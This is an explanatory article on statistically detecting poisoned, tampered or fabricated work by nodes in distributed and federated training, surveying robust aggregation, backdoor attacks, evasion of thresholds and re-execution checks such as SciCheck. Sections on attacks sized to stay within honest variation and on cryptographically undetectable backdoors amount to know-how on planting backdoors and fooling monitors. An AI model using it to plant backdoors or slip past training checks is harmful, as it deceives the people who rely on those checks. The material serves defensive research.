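# Detecting poisoned or tampered training nodes in distributed machine learning through statistical checks

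## What can go wrong on a training node, and what the parties can agree beforehand

Distributed machine learning trains a single model on many computers at once. Technology companies use it when a model and its data are too large for one machine. Hospitals and banks use it because they cannot pool their records, and joint training lets them share a model without sharing the records. Each machine or organisation that does part of the work is called a node. Engineers call a node a "worker" in a cluster and a "client" in federated learning, where the data stay with their owners.

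The finished model combines what all the nodes sent, so one node can spoil it by training on corrupted data, running the wrong program or reporting work it never did. The other parties can rarely see directly what happened on that node, but they have some of its numbers and can compare these with reference values, meaning what the numbers ought to be. A statistical check sets the largest gap between the two that honest work would plausibly produce and flags anything larger as suspect.

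### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. A coordinating server sends the current weights θ of the model to the nodes. Node k runs the training program for a few steps on its own data, ends with slightly different weights θₖ, and sends back the difference, Δₖ = θₖ − θ, which is its update. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the shared weights. Under federated averaging (FedAvg), a widely used rule, a node counts in proportion to the number nₖ of its training examples:

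new θ = θ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ, where n is the total over all nodes.

In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) ran this procedure for 50 rounds with ten clients that jointly trained a classifier of hand-drawn sketches. They adjusted only the last layer of the network, so each client sent 12,810 numbers per round. The server gets both these numbers and the example count from the client. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists an attack in which a client trains on a small dataset but claims a large one to collect a bigger reward.

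In a cluster, the coordinator owns the data and usually distributes it to the workers at random, so their shares are similar. The coordinator can also check a suspicious result by giving the same share to a second worker and comparing the results. Federated learning removes both advantages. According to Raj P V and colleagues, the server has no access to the clients' data and no control over them. A dishonest client also controls its own learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data. Even honest clients differ from one another, which is called heterogeneity. In the sketch experiment, before any tampering, circles made up about 2.6% of one client's training examples and about 21% of three other clients' combined examples.

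Some systems have no server. Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *Security of Distributed Machine Learning*, studied networks in which each node exchanges weights only with its neighbours and all nodes must eventually agree. This requirement to agree spreads a compromised node's error to the honest nodes.

### Four ways a node can deviate

A node may poison its data by changing or adding training examples to alter what the model learns. In one of Perifanis and Pavlidis's attacks, malicious clients relabelled every circle as a donut but otherwise followed the protocol, so the agreed code ran unaltered and worked correctly. The damage depended less on the number of attackers than on how much of the circle data they held. With three malicious clients holding 64% of it, the model classified 12.6% of test circles as donuts, but with five holding 21%, the rate was 0.6%, the same as without an attack. They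 also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger. Malicious clients added a small white pattern to a fifth of their sketches and labelled those as donuts. With three such clients, the final model misclassified 21.9% of test sketches bearing the pattern, while its accuracy on ordinary sketches fell by only 0.3 percentage points, too little for an accuracy test to reveal the attack.

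Code modification means running a program, library or setting other than the agreed one. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) describes "anti-training", in which the client's program negates the loss (the measure of error that training should reduce), so that training increases the error instead. Changing a single setting can also stop a node from learning. The classifier that Zhang and Zhu examined has a constant that sets how much errors on the training data matter. If the constant is zero, the best solution is a row of zeros whatever the data contain. Such deviations also happen by accident. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes Amazon engineers' system for validating training runs, reports that a library older than the surrounding code requires can change the results without raising any error.

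A node can also train as agreed and then alter the update before sending it. Raj P V and colleagues describe model replacement, in which the attacker crafts and enlarges its update so that it cancels the honest ones in the average and replaces the shared model with the attacker's own. The agreed training program may be untouched, since the change comes after it finishes. An attacker who instead flips the sign of the gradients inside the training loop has modified the program, although the server might receive the same numbers either way.

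Finally, a node may fabricate its work. Raj P V and colleagues call such participants free-riders. They avoid the computation by sending, for instance, random numbers drawn to resemble a real update, while the agreed code stays intact on the disk and never runs. Where one party trains a whole model and others verify it afterwards, that party may similarly make up the record of the entire run.

Comparing program files therefore checks for only one of these deviations, code modification, and an intact file does not rule out the others. Theorists often ignore these distinctions and use the term "Byzantine node" for any node that may send arbitrary messages, whether through fault or malice.

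Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, writing at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, covered much of the same ground in the earlier *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020). They listed poisoned data, changed training settings and directly changed weights as threats to the training phase. They noted that all of these require a powerful attacker with full access to the developer's computers, and they recommended integrity protection, logging and checks on staff. When training is spread across separate organisations, every operator has that access to its own machine, including the logs.

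### What the parties can fix in advance

Before training starts, the parties can write down much of how it should go. Several entries in the table below use a hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file. If anything in the file changes, the hash changes too. Publishing the hash commits the owner to that file, since they can no longer swap it unnoticed.

| Part | What the parties can agree | What counts as a match | What a match leaves open |
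|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Architecture (types and sizes of layers) | Identical | How the node trained it |
| Parameters | Initial weights | Identical, by hash | Everything after the start |
| Parameters | Random seed, which fixes shuffling and other random choices | Identical | Rounding differences between machines |
| Parameters | Learning rate, batch size, number of local passes | Identical | Whether the node used the values it declared |
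| Parameters | Permitted update size (a ceiling on the length of Δ) | At or below the ceiling | Harmful updates of ordinary size |
| Data | Label proportions | Within a tolerance | Wrong labels in the right proportions |
| Data | Mean and spread of each feature | Within a tolerance | Changes to a few examples, such as a backdoor trigger |
| Data | Hash of the dataset | Identical | Whether the data were clean when the owner hashed them |
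| Code | Hash of the program files | Identical | Whether the node ran those files |
| Code | Library versions | Identical | A doctored library under the right version number |
| Code | Order of operations, including the order of data batches | Same order, results equal up to rounding | Whether the data themselves were sound |

Plumbline shows how an engineering team draws the line between exact and approximate matches. Wen and colleagues require the code version, the library versions, the processed data rows and the loaded weights to match their references exactly. For the gradients of one training step, where rounding makes exact equality impossible, they compute the relative error

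s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖,

in which g is the gradient under test and g_ref the reference gradient. A part of the model fails if s exceeds four times the larger of two noise levels: the difference between two runs of the unchanged recipe, and the difference between the reference at low and at high numerical precision. The system looks for faults. Against an attacker the same bound would be weaker protection, because someone who knows it can try to stay beneath it.

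The table omits the final weights because the parties have no single correct result to write down. Two honest runs of the same procedure from different random starting points end in different, equally valid weights (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026, in *SciCheck*). But if the parties fix the starting weights and the order of the batches, a few steps of training become repeatable up to rounding. Using re-execution to prove what a node ran depends on this repeatability.

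Parties will find it harder to agree on data terms in federated learning than in a cluster. In the sketch experiment, circles made up about 11% of training examples overall, but a common rule of "about 11% circles" would have rejected honest clients that had far fewer or far more. Each client would need to declare its own proportions, which would reveal something about its private data, and a client that plans to cheat could declare whatever suits its plan. The declaration would still be of some use if someone could inspect the data. If a client had committed to 21% circles and later relabelled them all, the inspection would find no examples labelled as circles.

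### Where a reference value comes from

"Negotiated reference value" is not a standard term. Nguyen and colleagues use the terms "specification" (the task's constraints, fixed at the outset), "blueprint" (the full description of one training run, fixed before it starts) and "baseline" (computed from the verifier's own run). Perifanis and Pavlidis use "root dataset" for clean examples that the server keeps for comparison. "Data poisoning" is an established term, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists it as a keyword in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

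It is simple to compare a node's report with a value the parties agreed beforehand, but they must trust that the agreed terms were sound when they set them and that the report is true. A node could declare the agreed learning rate and train with a different one. Berghoff and colleagues suggest having a trustworthy party certify the data, which moves part of that trust to the certifier.

A trusted party can also produce the reference itself, by training on data it knows to be clean. FLTrust, a method that Perifanis and Pavlidis tested on their sketch classifier, works this way. In every round the server trains on a root dataset, in their case 1,000 sketches, and obtains its own update Δ₀. It then gives each client the score

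sₖ = max(0, cos(Δₖ, Δ₀)),

which is 1 if the client's update points in the same direction as the server's and 0 if it points sideways or backwards. The server shrinks or stretches all client updates to the length of its own and averages them in proportion to their scores. Honest clients scored only 0.38 to 0.43 on average, since their data differed from the server's, and malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29. With three malicious clients out of ten, the backdoor's success rate dropped from 21.9% to 1.8%. When all ten were malicious it dropped only from 54.7% to 50.2%, because the method can merely redistribute influence among the clients it has. Anyone who relies on such a reference has to trust the party that holds the root data, and to believe that those data resemble what honest clients have.

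The last option is to take the reference from the other nodes, for example the median of their updates. This is attractive in federated learning because it needs no clean data or prior contract, but it requires an honest majority whose members resemble one another. With five nodes, the median of any single weight change stays within the range of the honest values if two nodes collude, but three colluding nodes can set it to any value they choose. Where anyone can join, one attacker can also easily inflate the number of nodes by enrolling under many identities, which is called a Sybil attack.

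### Brokered learning, an early agreement on terms

*Brokered Agreements in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Fung and Beschastnikh, 2019) describes a system that combines terms set in advance with a trusted party's data. It separates the curator, who wants a model, from a neutral broker, who runs the training. The curator sets the type of model, the training interface and a validation dataset. Data providers who accept the terms join through the broker without handing over their data. "Agreement" is a slightly loose word here, because the design assumes no prior agreement between curator and providers, and providers can only accept or decline the terms.

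In TorMentor, Fung and Beschastnikh's prototype, the broker tests a random 10% of updates against the curator's validation data and rejects any that lowers accuracy by more than a set threshold. Providers must solve a computational puzzle before each submission, and each failed test makes a provider's next puzzle harder, which slows repeat offenders. Fung and Beschastnikh tested the prototype on credit card records with providers who had flipped their labels, a fixed attack that was not designed to pass the broker's test. With a threshold of 2%, training recovered even when half the providers were poisoners. When 75% were poisoners, the penalties came too slowly, and the model lost most of its accuracy within 20 seconds. A stricter threshold removed poisoners sooner, but setting it too low also penalised honest providers, so the model did badly at first.

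### False positive rate and power

That last result is an ordinary consequence of tightening a check. Nguyen and colleagues define a false positive as rejecting an honest training run and a false negative as accepting a dishonest one. The false positive rate is the share of honest nodes or runs that a check rejects. Power is the probability that the check flags a deviation of a given size, which equals one minus the false negative rate for that deviation.

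Suppose a node has agreed to train on e-mails of which half are spam. An auditor draws 100 of its e-mails at random and rejects the node if fewer than 40 or more than 60 are spam. An honest node will fail this check by chance about 3.5% of the time. If poisoning has raised the true share of spam to 60%, the check will catch the node only about 46% of the time. If the true share is 70%, it will catch the node about 98% of the time. Narrowing the permitted range to 45–55 would catch the 60% node about 82% of the time, but would also reject an honest node about 27% of the time.

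Error rates that look tolerable for one node can cause problems in a large group. Among 1,000 nodes, ten of which have the 60% share, the wider range flags about 35 honest nodes and four or five poisoned ones, so most flagged nodes are honest. An honest node that faces a fresh draw in each of 50 rounds has roughly a one-in-six chance of passing every time, so the parties also have to agree whether their false positive rate applies to a single round or to the whole run.

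## Theory: how large a deviation a statistical check can see

The spam audit tested one number, the share of spam in a sample. An update contains one number per weight, often millions. Honest nodes differ a little in every one, so an attacker can hide changes within that variation.

Suppose honest updates scatter around a common mean μ with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates, where d is the number of weights. A check is then a test of the hypothesis that a node's update comes from this distribution, and it rejects the node if the update lies farther from μ than a set limit. The squared deviation averages σ² per coordinate, or about dσ² in total, so a typical honest update lies about σ√d from μ. A limit much below that distance will reject most honest nodes.

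### A shift inside the honest spread

Now suppose the malicious nodes all send μ − zσ, which lowers every coordinate by z standard deviations. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) defines the A Little Is Enough attack this way. The malicious updates lie zσ√d from the mean. When z is below 1, they are closer to the mean than a typical honest update, so they pass a distance check. Checking each coordinate separately does not help either, because at z = 0.9 about 37% of honest values lie farther from the mean, if the values follow a normal distribution.

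Take 50 nodes, 10 of them malicious, with z = 0.9 and units chosen so that σ√d = 1. The malicious nodes make up a fifth of the group, so they shift the average update by 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The random errors of the 40 honest nodes partly cancel and move the average by about √40 / 50 ≈ 0.13. In a single step the two are similar in size. Over 100 steps the shifts all point the same way and add up to 18, while the honest errors point in random directions and add up to only about 1.3. (The learning rate scales both figures equally.)

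Replacing the average with a more robust summary can make matters worse. In each coordinate, the ten malicious values are 0.9σ below the mean, so the median of all 50 values moves down to the point with 15 of the 40 honest values below it. That point is 0.32σ below the mean, so the median update shifts by 0.32 per step. Krum, a rule that selects the single update closest to its neighbours, would select a malicious one. The malicious updates are identical to each other, and each lies 1.35 from an honest update, while two honest updates typically lie 1.41 apart because both contain noise.

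A one-round check can do better by looking at direction. Honest noise spread evenly over a million coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.001 along any one direction fixed in advance, while the malicious updates all move 0.9 in the same direction. The server does not know that direction, but it can search for the one in which the updates vary most and reduce the weight of the nodes responsible. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) builds a filter on this principle. The filter's advantage shrinks when honest noise is concentrated in a few directions, because an attacker can move the malicious updates along one of them.

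### Pooling over rounds

The shift grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the noise only with its square root, so the server can detect smaller shifts by averaging each node's updates over time. After T rounds, an honest node's average lies about 1/√T from μ, while a malicious node's average stays 0.9 away. The honest node is therefore closer to μ from the second round on (0.71 against 0.9), and after 100 rounds its distance is 0.1. Malicious nodes start to stand out after about 1/z² rounds. An attacker who reduces z to 0.1 can stay hidden for about 100 rounds, but shifts the average by only 0.02 in each.

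Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that some memory of this kind is necessary. For some training problems, a rule that keeps no record of which node sent what in earlier rounds cannot reach the best model, however long it runs. Its error stays at or above the order of δdσ²/a, where δ is the malicious share of the nodes and a measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The median, Krum and the trimmed mean (an average that leaves out the highest and lowest values in each coordinate) are all rules of this type.

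Their remedy is worker momentum. Each node sends a running average of its gradients,

mₜ = (1 − β) gₜ + β mₜ₋₁,

which with β = 0.9 covers roughly the last ten rounds. The server then clips each running average, shortening any that lies too far from the previous round's result. In experiments on small colour photographs, five of 25 nodes carried out A Little Is Enough, and this combination brought training very close to its result without attackers. The attack was a fixed one, with no adjustment for the momentum.

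The arithmetic above rests on assumptions that real training only partly satisfies, such as noise being independent from round to round. Su and Xu (2019) point out in *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning* that nodes often reuse a fixed set of examples, which makes the results of different rounds highly dependent. A hundred rounds may then add much less information than a hundred independent draws. Su and Xu also observe that honest nodes with few examples and many weights have large errors, which are difficult to tell from an attack. Using four times as many examples per update would halve σ and, with it, the shift that an attacker can hide.

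The mean μ also changes as the model learns. If the attackers push the weights away from the optimum, the honest gradients push them back, and the drift stops where the two balance. In the example, this happens where the honest gradient has a length of 0.18. The more sharply the loss curves, the closer that point is to the optimum, which is why the error bound has the curvature a in its denominator. The total of 18 applies to a loss so flat that the honest gradients barely counter the drift.

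The attackers need good estimates of μ and σ. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that attackers see everything the honest nodes compute. In practice, colluding nodes can estimate both values from their own data, and the estimates improve the more their data resemble everyone else's.

Pooling also fails if the attacker can switch nodes. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if different nodes may be malicious in each round, their lower bound applies to every algorithm, including those with memory. They suggest registering participants beforehand. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) tested this weakness in a small simulation with three nodes and 3,000 rounds, in which the malicious role moved from node to node. Training with worker momentum visibly drifted towards worse solutions, and it drifted farther under a stronger attack.

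### Why peer comparison needs an honest majority

So far the server has measured distances from μ, but in practice it has to estimate μ from the same updates it is checking. With 10 malicious nodes out of 50, the group average after many rounds lies 0.18 from the honest nodes and 0.72 from the malicious ones, so the malicious nodes still stand out. With 30 malicious nodes, the average lies 0.54 from the honest nodes and 0.36 from the malicious ones. The honest nodes then look more suspicious than the malicious ones, and additional rounds strengthen this wrong conclusion.

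No method of summarizing the nodes' reports can guarantee a correct result when half the nodes may be malicious. If 25 nodes report one value and 25 report another, the server receives the same messages whichever half is honest, so any rule that is right in one case is wrong in the other. Karimireddy and colleagues state that, in general, the error can be unbounded once more than half the nodes are malicious. The same limit applies when several nodes repeat one calculation and the server compares their answers. Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2024) explain in *Game of Coding* that exact recovery then requires at least one more honest node than dishonest ones.

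Nodehi and colleagues also describe a setting in which a single honest node is enough to limit the error. Nodes estimate one number and earn a reward only if the collector accepts their reports. Honest reports err by at most Δ. The collector accepts the reports if the highest and lowest differ by no more than a chosen multiple of Δ, and uses the midpoint of those two as its estimate. If the permitted range is 2Δ, an accepted estimate can be wrong by at most 2Δ, because the midpoint is within Δ of the honest report, which is within Δ of the true value. Adding malicious nodes does not increase the attacker's pay-off. The protection works only against attackers who want the reward, because an attacker who just wants to sabotage the work can force a rejection every time by sending an absurd number.

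### What honest differences add

This analysis assumes that honest nodes share the same μ. In federated learning they usually do not, and their differences persist from round to round. If an honest node's data keep its updates 0.9 from the group mean, averaging them over any number of rounds will leave them as far out as those of a malicious node with z = 0.9.

Karimireddy and colleagues, in the paper on bucketing, turned this into a lower bound. The server cannot tell whether an odd-looking update comes from an attacker, whose contribution it should ignore, or from an honest node with rare and valuable data. If the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean is ζ², then for any algorithm there are training problems on which the final squared gradient is at least of order δζ², however many rounds it runs. At the best model, the squared gradient would be zero.

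They also designed an attack that no comparison of updates can identify, because the malicious nodes copy one honest node's update exactly. The copying gives that node's data too much influence. With five copying nodes out of 25, a handwritten-digit classifier trained with Krum reached 90.4% accuracy when honest nodes had similar data, but only 37.3% when each held different digits. Plain averaging still reached 92.7%, so using Krum lowered accuracy far more here than the attack did on its own.

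Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, found that differences between honest nodes also reduce the number of attackers that training can tolerate. They allow these differences to grow with the gradient itself and require only that the mean squared distance of honest gradients from their average stays below

G² + B² × (length of the average honest gradient)².

G measures the disagreement that remains at the best model, and B how fast disagreement grows away from it. No algorithm can give a guarantee unless the malicious share is below 1/(2 + B²). Below that limit, with f malicious nodes out of n, the unavoidable error is proportional to G² × f / (n − (2 + B²)f). For the group of 50 nodes with ten attackers, the formulas give these values:

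| B² | Malicious share at which every guarantee fails | Multiplier of G² with 10 of 50 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/5 | No bound: the error can be arbitrarily large |

The proof uses two scenarios that look identical to the server. In both, f nodes report data that favour one model, another f nodes report data that favour a second model, and the rest are nearly indifferent. The scenarios differ only in which of the two groups is reporting false data. Any model the server chooses will be poor in at least one scenario. A larger B allows the remaining nodes to be more indifferent, so the two favoured models can be farther apart.

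The floor disappears if G is zero, which means that one model suits every honest node's data perfectly. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that very large networks come close to this, since they can fit all the data at once. The honest gradients then converge as training proceeds, and an attacker becomes easier to detect. However, the proven guarantee holds only if B² is below 1/(60cδ), where c describes the quality of the aggregation rule. The published proof for clipping gives c = 4,000, so with a tenth of the nodes malicious, B² would have to be below 1/24,000. That constant was not optimised, and clipping worked far better in the accompanying experiments than the proof guarantees.

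### Noise added for privacy

Honest nodes in federated learning may add random noise to their updates for differential privacy, which limits what others can infer about each node's data. This noise widens the spread of honest updates. A smaller privacy parameter ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

If each honest node in the example adds privacy noise with a standard deviation of 2σ per coordinate, the typical honest distance rises from 1 to √5 ≈ 2.24. A malicious node can then send a shift of 2.01 and still be at 0.9 of that distance. Together, the ten malicious nodes move the average by 0.40 per step instead of 0.18. They don't need to add privacy noise themselves.

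Pooling rounds does not recover the loss. Under the privacy theorem in the 2025 paper by Allouah and colleagues, the noise variance in each round must grow in proportion to the planned number of rounds, T, for ε to hold over the whole run. Averaging over all T rounds divides the variance by T, which only cancels that increase.

The same paper partly remedies this by having each pair of nodes share a secret random seed. One node adds noise generated from the seed, and the other subtracts the same noise. This shared noise cancels in the sum, so the average becomes more accurate. But the server has to check the separate updates, and each still contains about as much noise as before. The filter that searches for the most variable direction handles such noise better than the median or trimmed mean, whose error bounds can be worse by a factor of up to d.

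With 100 nodes, five of them carrying out the A Little Is Enough attack, the method reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits, the same as training with a trusted server and no attackers. Ordinary training in which each node protected its own data separately reached only about 30%. The privacy protection in the experiment was weak. With ε = 27.8, the formal guarantee allows one node's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about a trillion. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) proves that some error is unavoidable for algorithms that are both private and robust.

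### When an undetected deviation is harmless

A natural reply to all these limits is that a deviation too small to detect may also be too small to matter. For the overall quality of the model, theory partly supports this. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with worker momentum, a suitable aggregation rule and similar data on every node, the average squared gradient shrinks roughly as

√( (dσ² / T) × (1/n + δ) ).

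The bound goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows, so the attackers can delay training but cannot stop it. With 50 nodes, five malicious ones raise the term in the last bracket from 0.02 to 0.12. Reaching the same bound then takes six times as many rounds, ignoring constants that are large in the proof.

Su and Xu reached a similar conclusion for attackers who may take over different nodes in every round. In their setting, honest nodes compute each gradient on all their data, which removes the noise from random batches. The final error is of order √(q/N) + √(d/N), with q malicious nodes, N training examples in total and d weights. If q is at most of order d, the error is of order √(d/N), the same as without attackers. Their proof requires the loss, averaged over the whole population, to have a single well-defined minimum, which deep networks generally lack.

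The reply fails for backdoors because convergence theorems concern the average loss over ordinary data, where a trigger almost never occurs. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a model that fails on every such input has an error rate only one in a million higher. The backdoor in Perifanis and Pavlidis's sketch classifier barely affected its accuracy on ordinary data. Karimireddy and colleagues set backdoors aside as a separate problem, and their paper on bucketing deals only with overall accuracy.

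### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

For some learning methods, better statistics cannot close this gap. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, considered a client who pays an outside firm to train a classifier. The firm keeps a secret key, with which it can alter any input very slightly and change the classifier's answer. They call the backdoor undetectable if no test that runs in a feasible time can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. Their proofs cover three cases, each under an assumption from cryptography or complexity theory:

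| Learner | Assumption | What the tester may examine |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, infeasible to reverse) | Only the model's answers |
| Random Fourier features, a network with one hidden layer of cosine units | Certain problems about lattices, on which some modern encryption relies, are hard | Weights, training data and random draws |
| A similar network with ReLU units | Finding a planted pattern in random data is hard | Weights, training data and random draws |

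In the first case, the firm adds a component that checks the input for a hidden, valid digital signature. Testers who can only query the model will never find an input that triggers this component, but someone who reads the weights might notice it.

The other two cases matter more for checks on training. In these networks the first layer consists of random numbers that stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer. The firm runs the agreed program on the agreed data and changes only the random numbers, which it draws from a distribution that appears normal but contains a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input uses this pattern to reverse the answer. Anyone who could detect the pattern efficiently could also solve the underlying hard problem. Hashes of the data and the program would match, and no efficient test of the weights would detect the change.

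These proofs apply to simple learners. Most modern networks train all their layers by gradient descent, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their construction as a proof of concept and leave open whether this kind of backdoor would survive such training.

The firm needs control of the random numbers to plant the backdoor, so agreeing the seed beforehand works as a defence only if the firm did not choose the numbers. If the firm draws the initial weights itself, it can plant the backdoor before publishing their hash, and the hash then commits everyone to the backdoored weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the randomness, that the firm prove it drew the numbers properly, or that several servers generate them jointly. In a simple joint procedure, each party publishes the hash of a secret random number, all then reveal their numbers, and the sum becomes the seed.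 No party can steer the result if at least one of them chose at random and everyone completes the procedure.

The firm must also use the agreed seed, and someone has to verify this by re-running the training or checking a cryptographic proof. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The defence covers only clients who can specify the whole procedure, so it excludes those who also rely on the firm to design the model.

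A dishonest node can still poison its data when the seed, program and initial weights are fixed and enforced. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that this route offers less secrecy when the hidden rule enters training only through the labels. If training can learn the rule from labelled examples, a defender with the model's weights and an equal number of such examples can recover the rule by running the same training. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as a rule based on one secret position in the input became easier to install, it also became easier to recover. A rule with a cryptographically hard key could not be installed or recovered.

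Kaneko's result concerns recovering the rule of a known backdoor, given examples of inputs that trigger it. It does not address how to detect that a backdoor exists, and the proof does not cover poisoned inputs that an attacker has tailored to the secret rule. A node that poisons its own data can still hide a backdoor as long as nobody else observes an input triggering it.

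## Experiments that compare a whole run with an agreed reference run

Many of the limits above arise because the server has to estimate the correct values from the nodes' own reports. If the parties have agreed on a full blueprint for the run, a verifier can also train the model and compare the two runs. Nguyen and colleagues tested this approach with SciCheck, a system for scientists who check one another's trained models. A scientist experiments privately with different settings, then posts a blueprint for the run they want checked. The blueprint is stored on a ledger that reveals any later alteration. The scientist and a verifier both train the model under that blueprint, and the verifier accepts or rejects the scientist's run. After a rejection, the scientist may post a new blueprint, but the ledger keeps a record of the failed attempt.

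### Why the verifier cannot compare the weights

Honest runs that start from different random weights also end with different weights, and fixing the random seed helps less than one might expect. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) took pairs of identical image classifiers, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send the copies to different solutions. The loss rose well above its value at either end along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, so the copies had not settled in the same low-loss region.

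Two networks can also differ only because their neurons are in a different order, but reordering the neurons to match did not remove the rise. The same change had much less effect once 0.5% of the training was over. But rounding differences between two machines can appear from the first step, so using the same seed does not guarantee the same result.

SciCheck's spot-checks therefore re-run only short stretches of training, starting from the scientist's saved weights and using the same batches, so that small differences have little time to grow. Its other checks compare summary statistics, which are similar across honest runs even when the weights are not.

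In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared 50 training runs of language models to see how closely they resembled each other, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in their initial weights and the order of their data. They went through the same phases of training and reached similar accuracy, but their individual answers agreed only moderately. Two of the ten largest runs were exceptions, with sudden spikes in the loss and unusual final accuracy, even though both were honest. A verifier who trains a single reference run could get one like these and then judge everyone else's runs by it.

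### What SciCheck measures

The scientist records a snapshot of every training step, containing 13 statistics (such as the loss and the length of the gradient) plus the gradient length in each layer. The verifier records the same statistics for the reference run and uses them to train an Anomaly Transformer, a neural network that scores how unusual a snapshot is compared with its neighbours.

The verifier rejects the submitted run if more than 30% of the run's steps score above a threshold that only 1% of the verifier's own validation steps exceed. It also rejects the run if the run's average "effective signal" (explained below) is less than 40% of the verifier's. To catch copying, it rejects the run if more than 5% of the run's snapshots are nearly identical to the snapshot from one epoch (one pass through the data) earlier.

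For the spot-check, the scientist divides the run into segments of 50 steps and saves the weights at the start and end of each. After every epoch the scientist publishes one hash that commits to all of that epoch's saved weights. The verifier draws ten segments at random, re-runs them and computes the error of each:

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖.

Here w is the starting point, w′ the end point that the scientist committed, and ŵ the end point that the verifier reached. The error is 0 if the verifier reproduces the segment exactly and 1 if the scientist's weights never changed. The verifier re-runs segments of the reference run and sets the tolerance to ten times the largest error. The idea of re-running segments comes from Proof-of-Learning, an earlier scheme that other researchers have since found ways to fool.

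### How sign flips weaken the effective signal

The effective signal measures how much the entries of a gradient point the same way. If they have mean ḡ and mean square q, it is

η = ḡ² / q.

It equals 1 if all entries are identical and 0 if the positive and negative ones cancel out. Suppose an attacker flips the sign of each entry with probability s. The expected value of an entry g is then (1 − s)g − sg = (1 − 2s)g, so the mean shrinks to about (1 − 2s)ḡ. Flipping a sign does not change a square, so q stays the same. Since η depends on the square of the mean,

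η after flipping ≈ (1 − 2s)² η.

Flipping 10% of the entries leaves 64% of the effective signal, flipping 30% leaves 16%, and flipping half leaves almost nothing.

If an honest run had the same effective signal as the verifier's run, the 40% cut-off would catch runs with more than about 18% of their signs flipped. Honest runs had a slightly lower effective signal, which put the limit between 14% and 18%, depending on the type of network. Consistent with this, the effective-signal check rejected every run with 30% or 50% of its signs flipped. With 10% flipped, it caught 29% of the runs for one network type and none for the other two.

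The formula is symmetric around one half, so this check can miss an attack that flips nearly all the signs. Flipping 90% of them leaves 64% of the signal, just as flipping 10% does. Flipping all of them leaves η unchanged, even though training then makes the model worse. Nguyen and colleagues did not test shares above 50%. A spot-check should easily expose a full reversal, because the verifier's weights would move in the opposite direction from the scientist's.

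### How many segments to re-run

Suppose the scientist never computed a share s of the segments and made up their records. A random draw lands on a genuine segment with probability 1 − s. If every fabricated segment fails when the verifier re-runs it, the run passes only when all k draws land on genuine segments, so

P(pass) ≤ (1 − s)ᵏ.

The true probability is slightly below this bound because the verifier never draws the same segment twice. With ten draws, a run that is 10% fabricated passes at most 35% of the time, and a run that is 30% fabricated passes at most 3% of the time. To catch 10% fabrication with 95% probability, the verifier needs 0.9ᵏ ≤ 0.05, where k is the number of segments drawn. This takes 29 segments, however long the run is, since 0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047.

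The scientist must commit the whole run before learning which segments the verifier will check. If the ledger reveals the draws epoch by epoch, a scientist who has seen all ten draws knows that nobody will check the remaining segments. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the scientist learns nothing about later draws from past ones.

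### The experiment

Nguyen and colleagues used three kinds of network: a classifier of particle-physics data, a classifier of cat and dog photographs, and an autoencoder that learns to reproduce handwritten digits. They tested each in three sizes, from about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, with three random seeds per size. In each of these 27 settings, one verifier judged 15 honest and 45 malicious runs, for a total of 1,620 runs. Two control experiments with differently trained verifiers added another 1,080 runs.

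The malicious scientists either flipped gradient signs in every step, corrupted part of the training data, or fabricated the last part of the run. Each attack affected 10%, 30% or 50% of its target. The corrupted data had wrong labels or, for the autoencoder, inverted pixels.

The table reports F1, the harmonic mean of the share of malicious runs that a check rejects and the share of its rejections that are correct. A perfect check scores 1. Each F1 value is calculated from five malicious runs and 15 honest ones, so a check that rejected every run would score 0.40.

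| | Particle data | Cats and dogs | Digit autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all checks | 0.966 | 0.906 | 0.976 |
| F1, spot-check alone | 0.966 | 0.922 | 0.976 |
| F1, statistics alone, after calibration | 0.558 | 0.433 | 0.609 |
| Honest runs rejected, all checks | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| 10%-fabricated runs accepted, all checks | 38% | 47% | 31% |

With all checks in place, the verifiers rejected every run with flipped signs or corrupted data, even at 10%. They missed only fabricated runs, accepting 2–4% of those with 30% fabricated and none of those with half fabricated.

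Re-running accounts for nearly all of this success. Adding the statistics to the spot-check changed nothing for two of the networks and slightly lowered the score for the third, because the effective-signal check rejected some honest runs.

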